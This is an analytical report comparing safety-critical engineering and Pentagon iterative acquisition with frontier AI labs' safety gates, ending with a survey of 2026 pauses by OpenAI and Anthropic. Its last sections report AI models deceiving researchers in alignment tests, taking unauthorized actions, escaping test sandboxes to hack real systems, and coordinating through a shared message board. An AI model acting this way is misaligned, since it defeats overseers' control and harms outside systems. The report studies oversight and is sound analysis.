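DO-178C, the main standard for certifying aircraft software, does not require any particular life cycle, although Ee and colleagues gave such software as an example of work that still suits the waterfall model. A team can work in short iterations as long as it produces the evidence regulators need before the aircraft can enter service. The amount of evidence depends on the worst effect a software failure could have.

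| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with each outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set coverage of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No set coverage of the code |

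Suppose a program lets the engines reverse their thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the throttle is at idle. At Level A, tests must show that each condition can change the result on its own. Three cases are enough, one with both conditions true and one with each condition false while the other is true. Someone other than the author must also check more of the work at Level A than at lower levels.

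Safety engineers assign the level by studying how the aircraft could fail, and a team that is running late cannot choose a lower level to save time. AI companies, by contrast, write their own capability thresholds and often can't apply them until after training.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has a 16-phase safety life cycle that runs from concept to retirement. Engineers analyze the hazards and decide how much protection each one needs, then design the system and validate it. If they change it later, they must return to the earliest phase that the change affects. The process allows iteration but keeps the safety target separate from the developers' schedule.

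The target comes from a stated risk tolerance. Suppose a reactor would overheat once every 10 years without protection, and the tolerable rate is once in 20,000 years. An automatic shutdown system may then fail no more than once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which puts it at the third of the standard's four integrity levels. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks state no risk tolerance, so no such target can be calculated from them.

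Such rules work only if each change leads to a new assessment. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a system called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. During development, the company raised the limit on MCAS's tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but an important safety assessment still used the smaller figure, so the system's formal acceptance rested partly on an outdated version. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. AI companies face the same danger when they keep training a model or give it new tools after its main safety tests.

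Teams can also build a safety case as the design develops. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British teams often start with a preliminary case based on the design and add test results before the system enters service. Offshore oil platforms in Britain cannot operate until a regulator accepts their safety case, a rule introduced after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people.

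A bad safety case can create false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. The safety case had passed through the proper process, much like Boehm's impeccable plan with no commitment behind it.

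Agile methods can work within such rules after some changes. SafeScrum, a Norwegian adaptation of the agile method Scrum to IEC 61508, uses short iterations for the software but leaves the hazard analysis and final validation outside them. It keeps safety requirements on their own list, so developers don't have to prioritize them against new features. Boehm (2009), in *Balancing Agility and Architecture*, proposed a similar approach for high-assurance software. Developers would work on a short, stable increment while others planned for change, and verification would continue throughout.

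Another approach, Cleanroom, combines incremental development with mathematical specification and statistical testing. IBM introduced it in 1987, and the National Academies' *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) described it as representative of the best practice at the time. Testers run the software on a random sample of its expected uses and estimate its reliability from the results. To be 95 percent confident that a program fails less than once in 10,000 uses, they need about 30,000 consecutive uses without a failure. The estimate assumes that future use will resemble the sample. A person trying to misuse an AI model searches for inputs that testers did not try, so the method provides little information about that risk.

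### Choosing a method by criticality

In *Balancing Agility and Discipline* (2003), Boehm and Turner compare projects by team size, how often requirements change, staff skill, organizational culture, and criticality. Criticality is the worst loss a defect could cause, ranging from lost comfort to lost money to one or many deaths. The more lives depend on a system, the more they favor plan-driven methods, in which the team specifies and documents its work in advance. They note that agile methods were still untested on safety-critical products at the time, and worry about the simple designs and thin documentation these methods produce.

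For frontier AI, these factors conflict, as Boehm's rules on formal methods did. The potential harm favors planning, but the unstable requirements favor agility. When some parts of a project suit planning and others suit agility, Boehm and Turner recommend separating them and using a suitable method for each. An AI company could design its security and shutdown controls to strict requirements and still experiment with training methods. This reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because the model is both the least predictable part and the most dangerous.

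In 2004, NASA planned to develop a new crewed spacecraft in spirals. The first spiral would take a crew into Earth orbit by 2014, and later ones would be for trips to the Moon. Two companies would fly competing prototypes in 2008 before NASA chose between them. Michael Griffin dropped both the spirals and the competing flights after he became head of NASA in 2005, because he wanted to shorten the gap between the shuttle's retirement and the first flight of its replacement.

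In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office warned that NASA was committing itself to a long development contract before it knew enough about the design. The spacecraft, now called Orion, carried no crew on its first two trips to space, in 2014 and 2022. Changes in national policy and funding caused part of the delay, so the decision against spirals can't explain all of it. Griffin was mainly concerned about the schedule, so his decision is weak evidence that spirals are unsafe for crews. It does show how easily a program can drop a planned comparison to meet a deadline.

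### What the successes share

Four features appear in several of the cases, but no project clearly had all of them.

| | CCPDS-R | Shuttle software | Predator | A-RCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration before users relied on the system | Yes | Yes | Briefly | Partly; updates continued in service |
| Separate acceptance before exposure | Yes | Yes | No | Not reported |
| Mature components | Partly; the language was a risk | Partly; the computers came from military aircraft | Yes | Yes |
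| Stable architecture | Yes, built first | Requirements kept changing | Yes | Yes, with replaceable parts |

CCPDS-R and the shuttle had the clearest separate acceptance steps, and they were also the two projects where a failure could have been catastrophic from the first day of use. The Predator had no such step, which was acceptable because the military had limited the consequences of losing an aircraft. That was a reasonable risk-driven choice for a drone, but an AI company should not copy it for a model that could do severe harm before the next version is ready.

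The most useful lesson for staged capability development is therefore to separate iteration from exposure. In *A Risk Driven Process Decision Table*, Boehm and colleagues suggest different intervals for internal builds and for deliveries to users, so a team can learn quickly without releasing every build. Exposure to a frontier model can begin with internal deployment, so acceptance should come before then, and a dangerous training run may need its own review.

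The other two features are harder to transfer. The National Research Council's *Critical Code* (2010) argues that incremental development is most valuable for unprecedented systems, where engineers can't rely on past designs, but that even these systems usually contain large parts with precedents. In the Predator and A-RCI, mature parts kept the first increments simple. A frontier model also uses familiar chips and software, but its risk comes from its new abilities. More iterations give developers more chances to discover those abilities but don't make them as predictable as a tested radar.

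### Selection bias in the record

Larman and Basili call their examples representative, but they chose them for a history that ends by urging people to promote iteration. Much of the evidence came from participants. The project manager supplied it for Trident, and Harlan Mills, an IBM engineer who had advocated incremental development for years, supplied it for the Navy's helicopter system. *Critical Code* is not fully independent either, since Boehm and Royce served on its committee.

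Larman and Basili cite a 1999 review of a sample of military projects worth $37 billion as evidence that the waterfall model fails. The review found that 75 percent had failed or were never used. Larman and Basili give no comparable figure for iterative projects, so they are comparing waterfall's failure rate with iteration's successes. Suppose that 100 teams use iteration and 40 succeed, but people write about only ten of the successes and one of the failures. A reader would see a success rate of 91 percent instead of 40 percent.

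Gansler and colleagues include two programs that ran into trouble, Global Hawk and the Littoral Combat Ship. They blame the warship's problems on poor discipline and unrealistic assumptions. That may be right, but if every failure is explained as poor application of the method, the cases can't reveal a weakness in the method. They also report that after the Pentagon endorsed spiral development, many programs "discovered" they had been using it, without changing what they did, so the label alone is a poor guide to which projects belong in the comparison.

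Official endorsements can have the same problem. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, cited Boeing's KC-46 refueling tanker as an example of modern iterative software practice. SpaceNews pointed out that the board had not mentioned the program's significant delays.

Even a complete record of these projects would be too short to rule out rare disasters. In 135 missions, no shuttle was lost because of software. Challenger and Columbia were both lost to physical causes. If every flight had carried the same risk, that record would still be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a fatal software failure about once in 46 flights.

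## Audits and post-mortems: defense programs that failed or overran

The US Department of Defense ran the largest trial of iterative development, adopting it as policy in 2000. Several of the programs that followed were canceled or cost far more than planned. Auditors examined these programs closely, so their failures are better documented than most of the successes.

### How the Pentagon changed the meaning of "spiral"

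Pagliano and O'Rourke's *Evolutionary Acquisition and Spiral Development in DOD Programs* traces the policy to the defense purchasing reforms of the 1990s. The main complaint was that programs took too long. Gansler and colleagues report that the average weapons program took about 80 months to develop in 1969 and 107 months in 1998, while carmakers cut their development time from about 90 months to 24. Programs that delivered within seven years overran their development budgets by 15 percent on average, compared with 42 percent for those that took more than 14 years. That doesn't prove that hurrying a program saves money, because difficult programs are usually both slow and expensive.

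Under the evolutionary acquisition strategy of October 2000, programs would field a basic system built from mature technology and then improve it. The Pentagon at first recommended spiral development only for software. Its *Operation of the Defense Acquisition System* (2003) extended spiral development to weapons in general and named it as one of two ways to carry out the strategy. The other was incremental development, in which officials knew the final requirements at the start. In spiral development, they knew what they wanted the system to achieve but would settle the detailed requirements later, as technology matured and users gave feedback.

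Boehm's early cycles were for learning, whereas the 2003 instruction aimed to get equipment to troops "quickly". Its requirement for mature technology would still have reduced risk if programs had obeyed it. But the cycle's purpose was now speed, and Gansler and colleagues even recommend overlapping successive spirals, which saves time by starting the next version before the results of the current one are in.

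Officials soon disagreed about what "spiral" meant. Inside Defense reported on an April 2002 memo in which the Pentagon's acquisition chief, Pete Aldridge, acknowledged "some confusion" about the word. Congress wrote a definition into law to stop programs from relabeling themselves as spiral. Each phase had to produce prototypes that troops could use, and a program could not go on to acquisition until it had met specific performance parameters, including measurable exit criteria. This gate was closer to Boehm's anchor points than the Pentagon's emphasis on speed was. Dillard and Ford, who simulated the Javelin missile program, described the Pentagon's version of "spiral" as "amorphous & unplanned".

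In 2005, Pentagon staff took part in work sessions to clarify the term "spiral development." According to the *Guide for Using the Incremental Commitment Model (ICM) for Systems Engineering* (2008), those sessions led to Boehm's later model. When the Department of Defense (2008) reissued its instruction that December, it kept evolutionary acquisition but dropped spiral development as a way to carry it out. AcqNotes' *Evolutionary Acquisitions*, a reference page for defense purchasing staff, attributes the removal to confusion over what the term meant.

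### Future Combat Systems

Future Combat Systems (FCS) was the largest acquisition program the US Army had ever planned. The Army wanted to design a whole brigade at once, with eight kinds of armored vehicle, drones, ground robots, sensors and missiles, all linked by a wireless network. RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), a post-mortem that the Army commissioned, traces many of its requirements to a 1999 speech by the Army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, who wanted the Army to be able to send a combat brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours. The vehicles therefore had to fit into a C-130 transport plane, which limited them to 19 tons, less than a third of the weight of an Abrams tank. A vehicle that light can't carry much armor, so the Army expected the network to compensate by letting crews find the enemy and act first.

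The plan depended on the assumptions that engineers could build a useful 19-ton vehicle and that information could replace armor. RAND found that these two capabilities were the most important and had the weakest technical support. A team following Boehm would have tested them first, while changing the design would still cost little.

The Army cut the time for concept and technology work before Milestone B, the review at which a program enters full development. Its original plan of February 2000 allowed six years for this work, but in late 2001 the Army moved the review forward from 2006 to 2003. Staff began drafting the requirements in March 2002 and had more than 550 by mid-July. They relied on DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to check that the requirements were feasible, but DARPA had little time and did not specialize in such checks.

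The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had doubts before the review and suggested splitting up the program, allowing more time, or demonstrating more of the technology first. The Army kept to its date, and FCS passed Milestone B in May 2003, before anyone had completed a technical analysis of most of its requirements. Francis (2009) testified to the Senate for GAO, in *Defense Acquisitions*, that only 40 percent of the critical technologies were nearing maturity, when Pentagon policy called for all of them to be mature. Engineers did not expect any of the vehicles to meet the 19-ton limit.

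Reviewers passed the program on condition that the Army complete several updates by November 2004. The Army postponed the follow-up to June 2005, and the updates still did not reassess the immature technologies. Many officials told RAND that the follow-up hardly mattered because the program had already moved into full development and was undergoing a major reorganization.

| | Milestone B, May 2003 | First restructuring, 2004–2005 | Second restructuring, 2007 |
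|---|---|---|---|
| Systems, apart from the network | 14 | 18 | 14 |
| Estimated program cost, in 2003 dollars | $77.8 billion | $120.2 billion | $113.2 billion |
| First operational capability | December 2010 | December 2014 | August 2015 |
| Brigades to equip per year | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

In the first restructuring, the Army restored systems it had put off in 2003 to save money. It also added four deliveries of early equipment for troops already fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Planners called these deliveries "spirals", a word that had come to mean an early shipment to the field, until they renamed them "spin-outs" in early 2005. According to RAND, the spin-outs took time from people who would otherwise have worked on the program's longer-term problems.

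The second restructuring removed about a quarter of the systems, but the estimated cost fell by only 6 percent. The Army said it had made the changes for budget reasons, not because its contractors had performed poorly.

By then the vehicles were failing at their main purpose. More armor and equipment required a larger engine and a heavier suspension, which added more weight. The Army raised its limit for a fully loaded vehicle in steps to 30 tons and gave up on the C-130 as the main transport, but never changed the formal 19-ton requirement. Meanwhile, roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan had shown that the intelligence the Army could then gather would not protect soldiers as well as armor did.

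RAND gives several reasons why this evidence had so little effect. Senior officials had promised Congress and the public specific abilities and found it hard to take those promises back. Program officials thought the independent review teams often lacked the expertise, objectivity or standing to influence decisions. Francis adds that the main contractor, Boeing, worked almost as the Army's partner. An agency that shares decisions with a contractor can become invested in them and less able to oversee the work.

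Congress eventually required a review in 2009 that could end FCS. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) recommended that the Pentagon set the criteria for that review in advance, and the Pentagon agreed. A year later it issued a technology standard suited to a program just starting out, although FCS was halfway through development. It issued no specific standard for software. By 2009 the Army had used about 60 percent of its planned development money and time and had only reached the preliminary design.

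Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced in April 2009, before the review took place, that he would cancel the vehicles. He doubted their design, thought they did not reflect the lessons of the two wars, and objected to the contractor's fees. The Pentagon formally canceled FCS in June. RAND puts spending at around $14 billion, while GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010) estimates $18 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Army Future Combat System (FCS) "Spin-Outs" and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)* reported that Boeing and its partner SAIC expected about $350 million more in cancellation penalties.

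Pressure to deliver early continued after the program ended. In December 2009 the Pentagon approved limited production of the first spin-out equipment, although it acknowledged that the equipment was immature, unreliable and not performing as required. The Pentagon attached restrictions, including further reviews, but GAO still thought troops might receive unacceptable equipment.

FCS had increments and formal reviews, but it was a spiral look-alike because its commitments were not based on evidence. The parties approved full development without anything like a feasibility rationale, and a date chosen in advance, rather than the largest remaining risk, determined what happened next. The review could have stopped the program but did not, because the people running it had already accepted that the date mattered more than what the review found.

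### Missile defense and concurrency

FCS never put its vehicles into production, whereas the American ground-based missile defense program put interceptors into service before anyone had tested their design against a target. This is an example of concurrency, which means starting a later stage, such as production, before finishing the tests of an earlier one. Concurrency differs from Boehm's advice to work out requirements, plans and design together, which is meant to expose conflicts before a team builds anything expensive.

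Each interceptor is a rocket that carries a "kill vehicle" into space, where the vehicle is supposed to destroy an incoming warhead by hitting it. In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the first interceptors to be ready by 2004. The Pentagon had exempted the Missile Defense Agency from its usual acquisition rules earlier that year, and the agency described its method as spiral development in two-year blocks.

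The agency placed the first interceptor in a silo in Alaska in July 2004. Earlier tests had hit targets, but they used a prototype kill vehicle and a substitute rocket. In the next two tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor did not leave its silo. The fielded design first hit a target in September 2006.

By then the agency had committed to an improved kill vehicle on the same terms. That version missed in its first two intercept tests, both in 2010. Investigators traced the second failure to vibration that disturbed the guidance system in space. The agency had already received 12 interceptors with the improved kill vehicle when it stopped deliveries in 2011. GAO reported in 2012 that the cost of demonstrating this version in flight had risen from $236 million to about $1 billion. Refurbishing the older interceptors was expected to cost $14 million to $24 million each.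 The improved version first hit a target in June 2014.

Between 1999 and 2017, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system hit its target in 10 of 18 intercept tests, and it succeeded again in 2019 and 2023. The Missile Defense Agency planned a redesigned kill vehicle to fix the system's reliability problems, but the Pentagon canceled it in 2019 because of design faults, after spending about $1.2 billion. The agency then paid two teams to develop competing interceptors and chose Lockheed Martin in 2024.

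Supporters of early fielding argued that the threat was too urgent to delay. North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and it went on to test a nuclear device in 2006 and an intercontinental missile in 2017. They thought an unreliable defense was better than none because it might stop an attack, and engineers could improve the interceptors in their silos.

The military can also fire several interceptors at each warhead. If each has the test record's 56 percent chance of hitting, four interceptors would all miss only about 4 percent of the time. But this assumes that they fail independently. A design fault like the vibration problem could make every interceptor of the same type miss. Concurrency makes this more likely because the factory builds the fault into more interceptors before a test can reveal it. AI companies that rely on several layers of safeguards face a similar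 problem if one weakness defeats every layer.

Urgency was a reasonable argument in 2004, when the country had no defense against such missiles. It was weaker for the improved version, because the first interceptors were already in place and the agency could have tested the new design before buying a dozen. It is weaker still for frontier AI. A faulty interceptor wastes money and may give leaders false confidence, but an undertested model can itself be the main source of danger. Urgency could justify the early use of an AI safeguard, or of a model that finds software flaws before attackers do, but the company would still have to show that the model's own dangerous abilities were under control.

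Missile defense also resembled Boehm's spiral model without following it. The agency worked in cycles and learned from them, but it committed to production and operation without the evidence that the model's milestones require.

### Global Hawk and the Littoral Combat Ship

Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, began with something close to spiral development. The Air Force fixed a price of $10 million per aircraft and held to its schedule, and designers could trade away almost any feature to meet those limits. They built prototypes and tested them in military exercises. The first model was flying over Afghanistan within about seven years of the request for designs, even though one prototype had crashed and an accident had damaged another.

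The Air Force had planned a second model that shared 90 percent of its parts with the first, but then ordered a bigger aircraft that could carry 50 percent more. Gansler and colleagues judged it virtually a new development. The Air Force also relaxed the price limit, compressed 20 years of purchases into 11, and kept adding requirements. By September 2007, development costs had risen by more than 270 percent.

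The second model of the aircraft did not get a new review of whether its design was worth the cost. Officials treated it as another iteration of a successful program and relied on results from the first model, which it hardly resembled. The armed Predator raised the same problem, and so would an AI model much more capable than its predecessor.

The plan for the US Navy's Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship for coastal waters, looked like textbook spiral development. The Navy would buy a few ships in two competing designs, learn from them, and then order an improved version. Replaceable equipment modules would let one hull do several jobs. But the Navy tried to go from program start to production in about two years, when major programs typically took 14.

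The program's requirements were not flexible either. The Navy had based the ships on commercial designs that did not meet all its specifications, but it insisted that the first two ships meet every one. The construction rules also grew, from 15,261 technical requirements in a February 2004 draft to 29,435 in the version issued that May. Because the shipyards were designing and building at the same time, they had to make some of the changes to sections they had already assembled.

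The estimated cost of the first ship rose from $215.5 million in the 2005 budget to $537 million in the 2009 budget. The Navy canceled the third and fourth ships in 2007 but later bought many more. It retired the first two in 2021, long before the end of their planned 25-year lives.

The Navy could have learned from the first two ships which requirements mattered, but it committed to all the requirements before either ship had sailed.

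| Program | What resembled a spiral | What was missing | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Combat Systems | Increments and formal reviews | Evidence before the main commitment | Look-alike |
| Missile defense | Two-year blocks and upgrades | Tests before production and use | Look-alike |
| Global Hawk, first model | Prototypes, fixed price, tradable features | A realistic study of full costs | Close to a spiral |
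| Global Hawk, second model | An upgrade based on experience | A new review for a new design | Look-alike |
| Littoral Combat Ship | Small first batch, two designs | Flexible requirements and time to learn | Look-alike |

### "It was never a true spiral"

Four of the five rows support a convenient defense of the spiral model. If the failed programs were look-alikes, their failures are not evidence against it. Gansler and colleagues come close to this position by suggesting that Global Hawk "ceased to follow a spiral development path" when the Air Force enlarged it.

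The defense that a failed program left out part of the method is sometimes a real explanation, but it should meet three conditions. Someone must have stated beforehand that the missing part belonged to the method, observers must have been able to see that it was missing before the program failed, and its absence must help explain how the failure happened. FCS meets all three. Boehm published his requirement for a feasibility rationale in 2000, GAO warned about immature technology before the 2003 review, and an honest feasibility check would have found that the vehicles were too heavy. Missile defense nearly meets them, since a flight test before production could have caught the vibration problem that affected a dozen interceptors.

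The defense of spiral development becomes unfalsifiable if a program's outcome decides whether it counts as spiral. Gansler and colleagues count the Predator as a success for spiral development even though its testing and production overlapped. Global Hawk received approval for development and early production at the same time in March 2001, a year before the changes that supposedly took it off the spiral path. If such overlap disqualifies missile defense, it should count against these two drones as well. Mature technology and the modest cost of losing an aircraft may explain their success better than spiral development does.

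A fair test would score programs on Boehm's six invariants using only documents written before the results were known. The scorers would not know which programs succeeded. If programs with high scores did no better than the rest, the method would have failed the test. Nobody seems to have run such a test on defense programs.

Even a valid defense of the spiral model may not help someone choosing a policy. Suppose the Pentagon tells 100 programs to use the model. Thirty follow it, and 24 of those succeed. The other 70 adopt only the vocabulary, and 21 succeed. The success rate is 80 percent among programs that followed the method, but 45 percent among all the programs told to use it. The second number matters more to a government or company that can order people to follow a process but can't make them follow it well. The 80 percent may also overstate the method's benefit, because easy programs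 have less reason to cut corners.

The departures also had similar causes. Leaders set dates before they had evidence, promised too much in public, accepted low estimates and added requirements to whatever seemed to be working. A process that works only without these pressures offers little protection, and companies racing to build frontier AI face most of them. A safety framework therefore needs some way to enforce a gate when the company that wrote it wants to move the gate. Congress provided one for FCS by ordering the 2009 review, but only after the Army had spent billions.

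### What audits can establish about causes

Audits are most reliable about timing. They can establish when officials committed money, what test results those officials had at that point, and who had already warned them. GAO raised its concerns about FCS before Milestone B, so they were not hindsight.

Cost growth is harder to interpret. By GAO's figures, the expected cost of FCS rose 77 percent, from $89.8 billion to $159.3 billion in 2009 dollars, while the combined cost of 27 major weapons programs that GAO assessed in 2007 had grown by 19 percent. But the program office attributed 90 to 95 percent of the increase in the first restructuring to changes that the Army had chosen to make, such as restoring the postponed systems. The gap was also smaller for research and development, where the FCS estimate rose by 39 percent, compared with 33.5 percent for the 27 programs. That comparison may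 understate the growth in FCS's development costs, since its most difficult development work was still ahead.

An audit also cannot rerun a program with one feature changed. FCS was huge, rushed and technically immature, and two wars undermined its central idea. Any of these might have been enough to make it fail. Francis warned that its difficulties "do not necessarily represent problems that could have been avoided", because they reflected how immature the program was. More careful reviews might not have produced a working brigade, but they could have revealed earlier that the Army would not get one, and so saved much of the money.

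Auditors also tend to examine troubled programs, and Congress required the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to report on the Army's Future Combat Systems every year. GAO judges programs by its own standard, that technology should be mature before a major commitment, so it will find immature technology in many failures. To show that immaturity causes failure, it would also have to count the programs that began with equally immature technology and succeeded. Waterfall programs had overrun for decades before the Pentagon adopted spiral development, so these cases can't show that iteration made matters worse.

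The evidence is strongest for a narrower claim, that early commitments added to costs. In the FCS vehicle program, missile defense and the Littoral Combat Ship, the documents show that officials made large commitments before the relevant tests, and that later tests or construction work exposed problems that were by then expensive to fix. This pattern adds to the case for a review before a larger training run and before internal deployment. Like the experiments, though, the audits did not measure injury to the public.

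### US defense policy in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon still favors iterative development, though it no longer uses Boehm's term "spiral". Since 2020 its rules have let managers choose among several "pathways", including one for software that requires a delivery to users at least once a year. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that the preferred pathway for software. That November he announced a broader overhaul that puts speed first. He argued that the department should accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk to troops who would otherwise go without them.

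GAO also recommends iteration. In 2023 it described how leading companies develop complex products in repeated cycles of design, testing and production, starting with a version that has only the most important features. Its June 2025 annual assessment of weapons programs found that major programs expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first capability, and that many were not making full use of these practices. This advice is compatible with GAO's objection to concurrency, because GAO wants short cycles to produce test results before officials commit to large purchases.

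Hegseth's argument makes sense for a military, because a late weapon and a faulty one can both get the same soldiers killed, and the department is responsible for those soldiers. For an AI company, project risk and public harm overlap much less.

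## Observed practice: what the labs' reviews have stopped, delayed and missed

Auditors of Pentagon programs could work from contracts, budgets and test reports, but outsiders studying AI companies rely mostly on announcements, news reports and a few reviews by evaluators the companies invited. These sources still record several occasions in the second half of 2026 when OpenAI or Anthropic stopped or delayed something.

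| When (2026) | What the company stopped or delayed | Reason | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: part of the work on Astra and its largest planned reinforcement learning run | It could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability | Other work on Astra, under strict controls; training of smaller models |
| By September 1 | Anthropic: some training environments and new product features | AI agents had taken unauthorized actions | Other training |
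| September 28 | OpenAI: launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Sale of earlier models; work on later ones |
| Announced November 30 | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse were below standard | Sale of existing models |
| Announced November 30 | Anthropic: full internal deployment of one frontier model | It needed more testing and stronger monitoring | Limited internal use |
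| Announced November 30 | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, from November to January | Security and alignment were below a new, higher standard | Smaller-scale research |

Each company made these decisions itself, and it was usually also the main source for the reasons.

### Finished models that the companies held back

The clearest case of a review stopping a product is GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated,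 and accessed apps*, reports that in those tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave up a product that people expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

But a model that deceives its users is also a bad product, so project risk and public harm were both reasons to stop the launch. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a model were obedient, popular and dangerous. The deception also fell outside the framework's capability thresholds, so OpenAI's staff evidently had the authority to stop a launch on other grounds.

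The earlier GPT-6 Astra comes closer to the harder test. OpenAI placed it at the Critical level for cybersecurity on September 1 and launched it that month. The model may well have had adequate safeguards by then, but the finding delayed it by weeks at most. Cancelling GPT-6.1 also affected customers only briefly, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The Next Web reports that Anthropic withheld its most powerful model, already finished, from the public in the spring, called for a coordinated slowdown across the industry, and then released the model anyway. In that account, the White House then "shut it all down", which makes this the one case where someone outside the company intervened. The intervention did not last, and by December Anthropic listed Claude Mythos 5.2 among its publicly available models, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining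 to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Withholding Mythos from the public made it harder for outsiders to misuse. The decision came too late to act as a check before internal deployment, because Anthropic's staff were already using an early version.

### Pauses after agents acted without permission

In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their internal test environments. Some hacked into real systems while pursuing their assigned goals, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

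Anthropic responded by pausing some training environments while it installed real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes, the isolated systems in which it runs untrusted models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, assigned pretraining researchers to safeguards and stopped developing some new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria, which made the reassignment closer to a real gate than a pause with a fixed end date would be.

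OpenAI also paused some training. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited both pauses to a recent open letter about slowing AI development. It also quotes Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, who wanted the next pause to come "before there's any absurd loss of control events". Boehm would have agreed, since the companies discovered their largest risk through an accident rather than a review.

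### The six-week training delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

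This and OpenAI's decision in August to hold back its largest reinforcement learning run are the closest either company has come to one of Boehm's anchor points. In each case, the company postponed a larger commitment because of a known weakness.

The delay also freed people to work on that weakness. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Six weeks of work by 100 people is more than 11 person-years.

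Outsiders can't easily tell how much difference the delay made. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend time on post-training that it might have done anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a false pause. Anthropic has not published its original training schedule, which would settle the question.

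The company had reasons besides safety to make the announcement. Several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with it, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Its shares rose about 7 percent after the news, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost much, although share prices move for many reasons.

### How much time the delays buy

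The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the six-week training delay. It found that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The estimate is low because it assumes that other research continues during the six weeks. Researchers can still improve training methods and run smaller experiments, with help from the company's existing models, and then apply what they learn when pretraining starts.

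Amodei had partly anticipated this objection. In a footnote that Rojas quotes, he says smaller-scale research will let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. He also calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two claims can both be true, since a model can arrive several weeks late while the most dangerous abilities, which may be several models away, arrive almost when they would have anyway. But if Lifland is right, the delay does little to slow the overall advance, and its value depends on how much Anthropic improves its security and alignment before January.

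The 14-day waiting period may have a larger effect. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it during that period for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. The table combines their results with Lifland's.

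| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

A 14-day wait can cause a delay of more than 14 days because it applies again to each new model. The total delay is still modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The figures also assume that the company follows the rule throughout the period of rapid progress, and Lifland's 60-to-90-day estimate generously applies it to every small improvement. All the figures come from one forecasting model, so the agreement between the two analyses does not confirm that the model is right.

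Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless. The offer would slow progress only a little, and its main weakness as a gate is that two weeks is probably too short for a serious outside review. METR's evaluators spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic, about as long as the wait Amodei recommends for everyone.

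### Problems that the reviews missed

OpenAI's most serious known miss lasted for months. The company trained models that all had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and it noticed only after its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, during a cybersecurity test. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz describes the episode as a reason to be more alarmed about supervision at the leading companies. Reviewers who check only a finished model's scores could easily miss a fault like this, because it was in how the company trained its models.

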